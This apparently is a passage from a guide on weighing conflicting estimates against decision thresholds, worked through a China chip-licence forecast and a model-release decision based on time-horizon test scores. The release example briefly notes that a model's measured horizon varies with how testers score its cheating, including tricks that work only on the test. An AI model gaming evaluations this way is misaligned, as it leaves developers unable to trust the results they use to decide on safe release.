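5. Does the remaining range cross the threshold at which the decision would change?

The analyst should check for shared sources before comparing intervals, because estimates that share sources tend to be correlated and should disagree less. If two estimates each have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference between them has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If the estimates are independent, a gap of at least $2s$ would occur by chance about 16% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, it would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so the analyst should look harder for an error.

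For a yes-or-no question, the threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm from releasing it if it is, and $K$ the cost of holding it back if it isn't. Holding it back is better when

$$p > \frac{K}{K + H}$$

If the harm would be 20 times the cost, the threshold is about 5%.

### A chip licence

Suppose an American official has to decide whether to license 500,000 H200 chips for China, and will refuse if they would increase China's gain in computing capacity that year by more than half. The official will approve the licence only if China will gain at least 1 million H100-equivalents from domestic production and smuggling.

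For 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips and Epoch AI forecast 1.5 million. Adding about 220,000 H100-equivalents from other Chinese makers and 50,000 to 500,000 from smuggling gives a total of 470,000 to 960,000 on the lower forecast and 1.15 million to 1.6 million on the higher one. The official would refuse on the lower forecast and approve on the higher one.

The first step of the test removes most of this conflict. The official's rule covers all computing capacity, but SemiAnalysis left out the cheaper chips with slower memory that make up half of Epoch AI's total, so Epoch AI's higher forecast fits the rule better. Because the forecasts cover different chips, the gap between their ranges doesn't mean either is wrong. They also use the same figure for stockpiled memory, so they aren't fully independent. SemiAnalysis made its forecast before Huawei's use of slower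 memory was clear, so the official can set that total aside as out of date.

The total is still uncomfortably close to the threshold of 1 million. If smuggling is at the low end, the total is 1.15 million, and it would fall below the threshold if domestic production were only 14% lower than estimated. If smuggling is at the high end, production would have to be 55% lower. The decision therefore depends heavily on smuggling, and the high figure for smuggling is ten times the low one. The official could wait for better evidence or license only 250,000 chips, which would halve the threshold. Even with little smuggling, production would then have to be 59% below the estimate to change the decision.

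### A model release

Suppose a developer restricts any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours to vetted customers, and its tests of a new model give results like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers score cheating.

These figures measure different things, and none quite fits the decision. The lowest excludes cheating that a criminal wouldn't mind, and the highest includes tricks that work only on the test. Averaging the scores would add no information because they come from the same attempts. The middle figure lacks data from some of the longest tasks, and its interval contains the 40-hour limit. The time horizon therefore can't be used for this rule.

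The developer may still be able to decide when its advisers disagree. Suppose the most sceptical adviser puts the chance that the model is dangerous enough to need restricting at 10%, and the most worried puts it at 60%. If releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model whenever that chance is above about 5%. Both estimates are, so it should restrict the model. If the two mistakes would do about the same harm, the threshold rises to 50%, which is between the two estimates, and the developer would need to close the loopholes in its tests and run them again.
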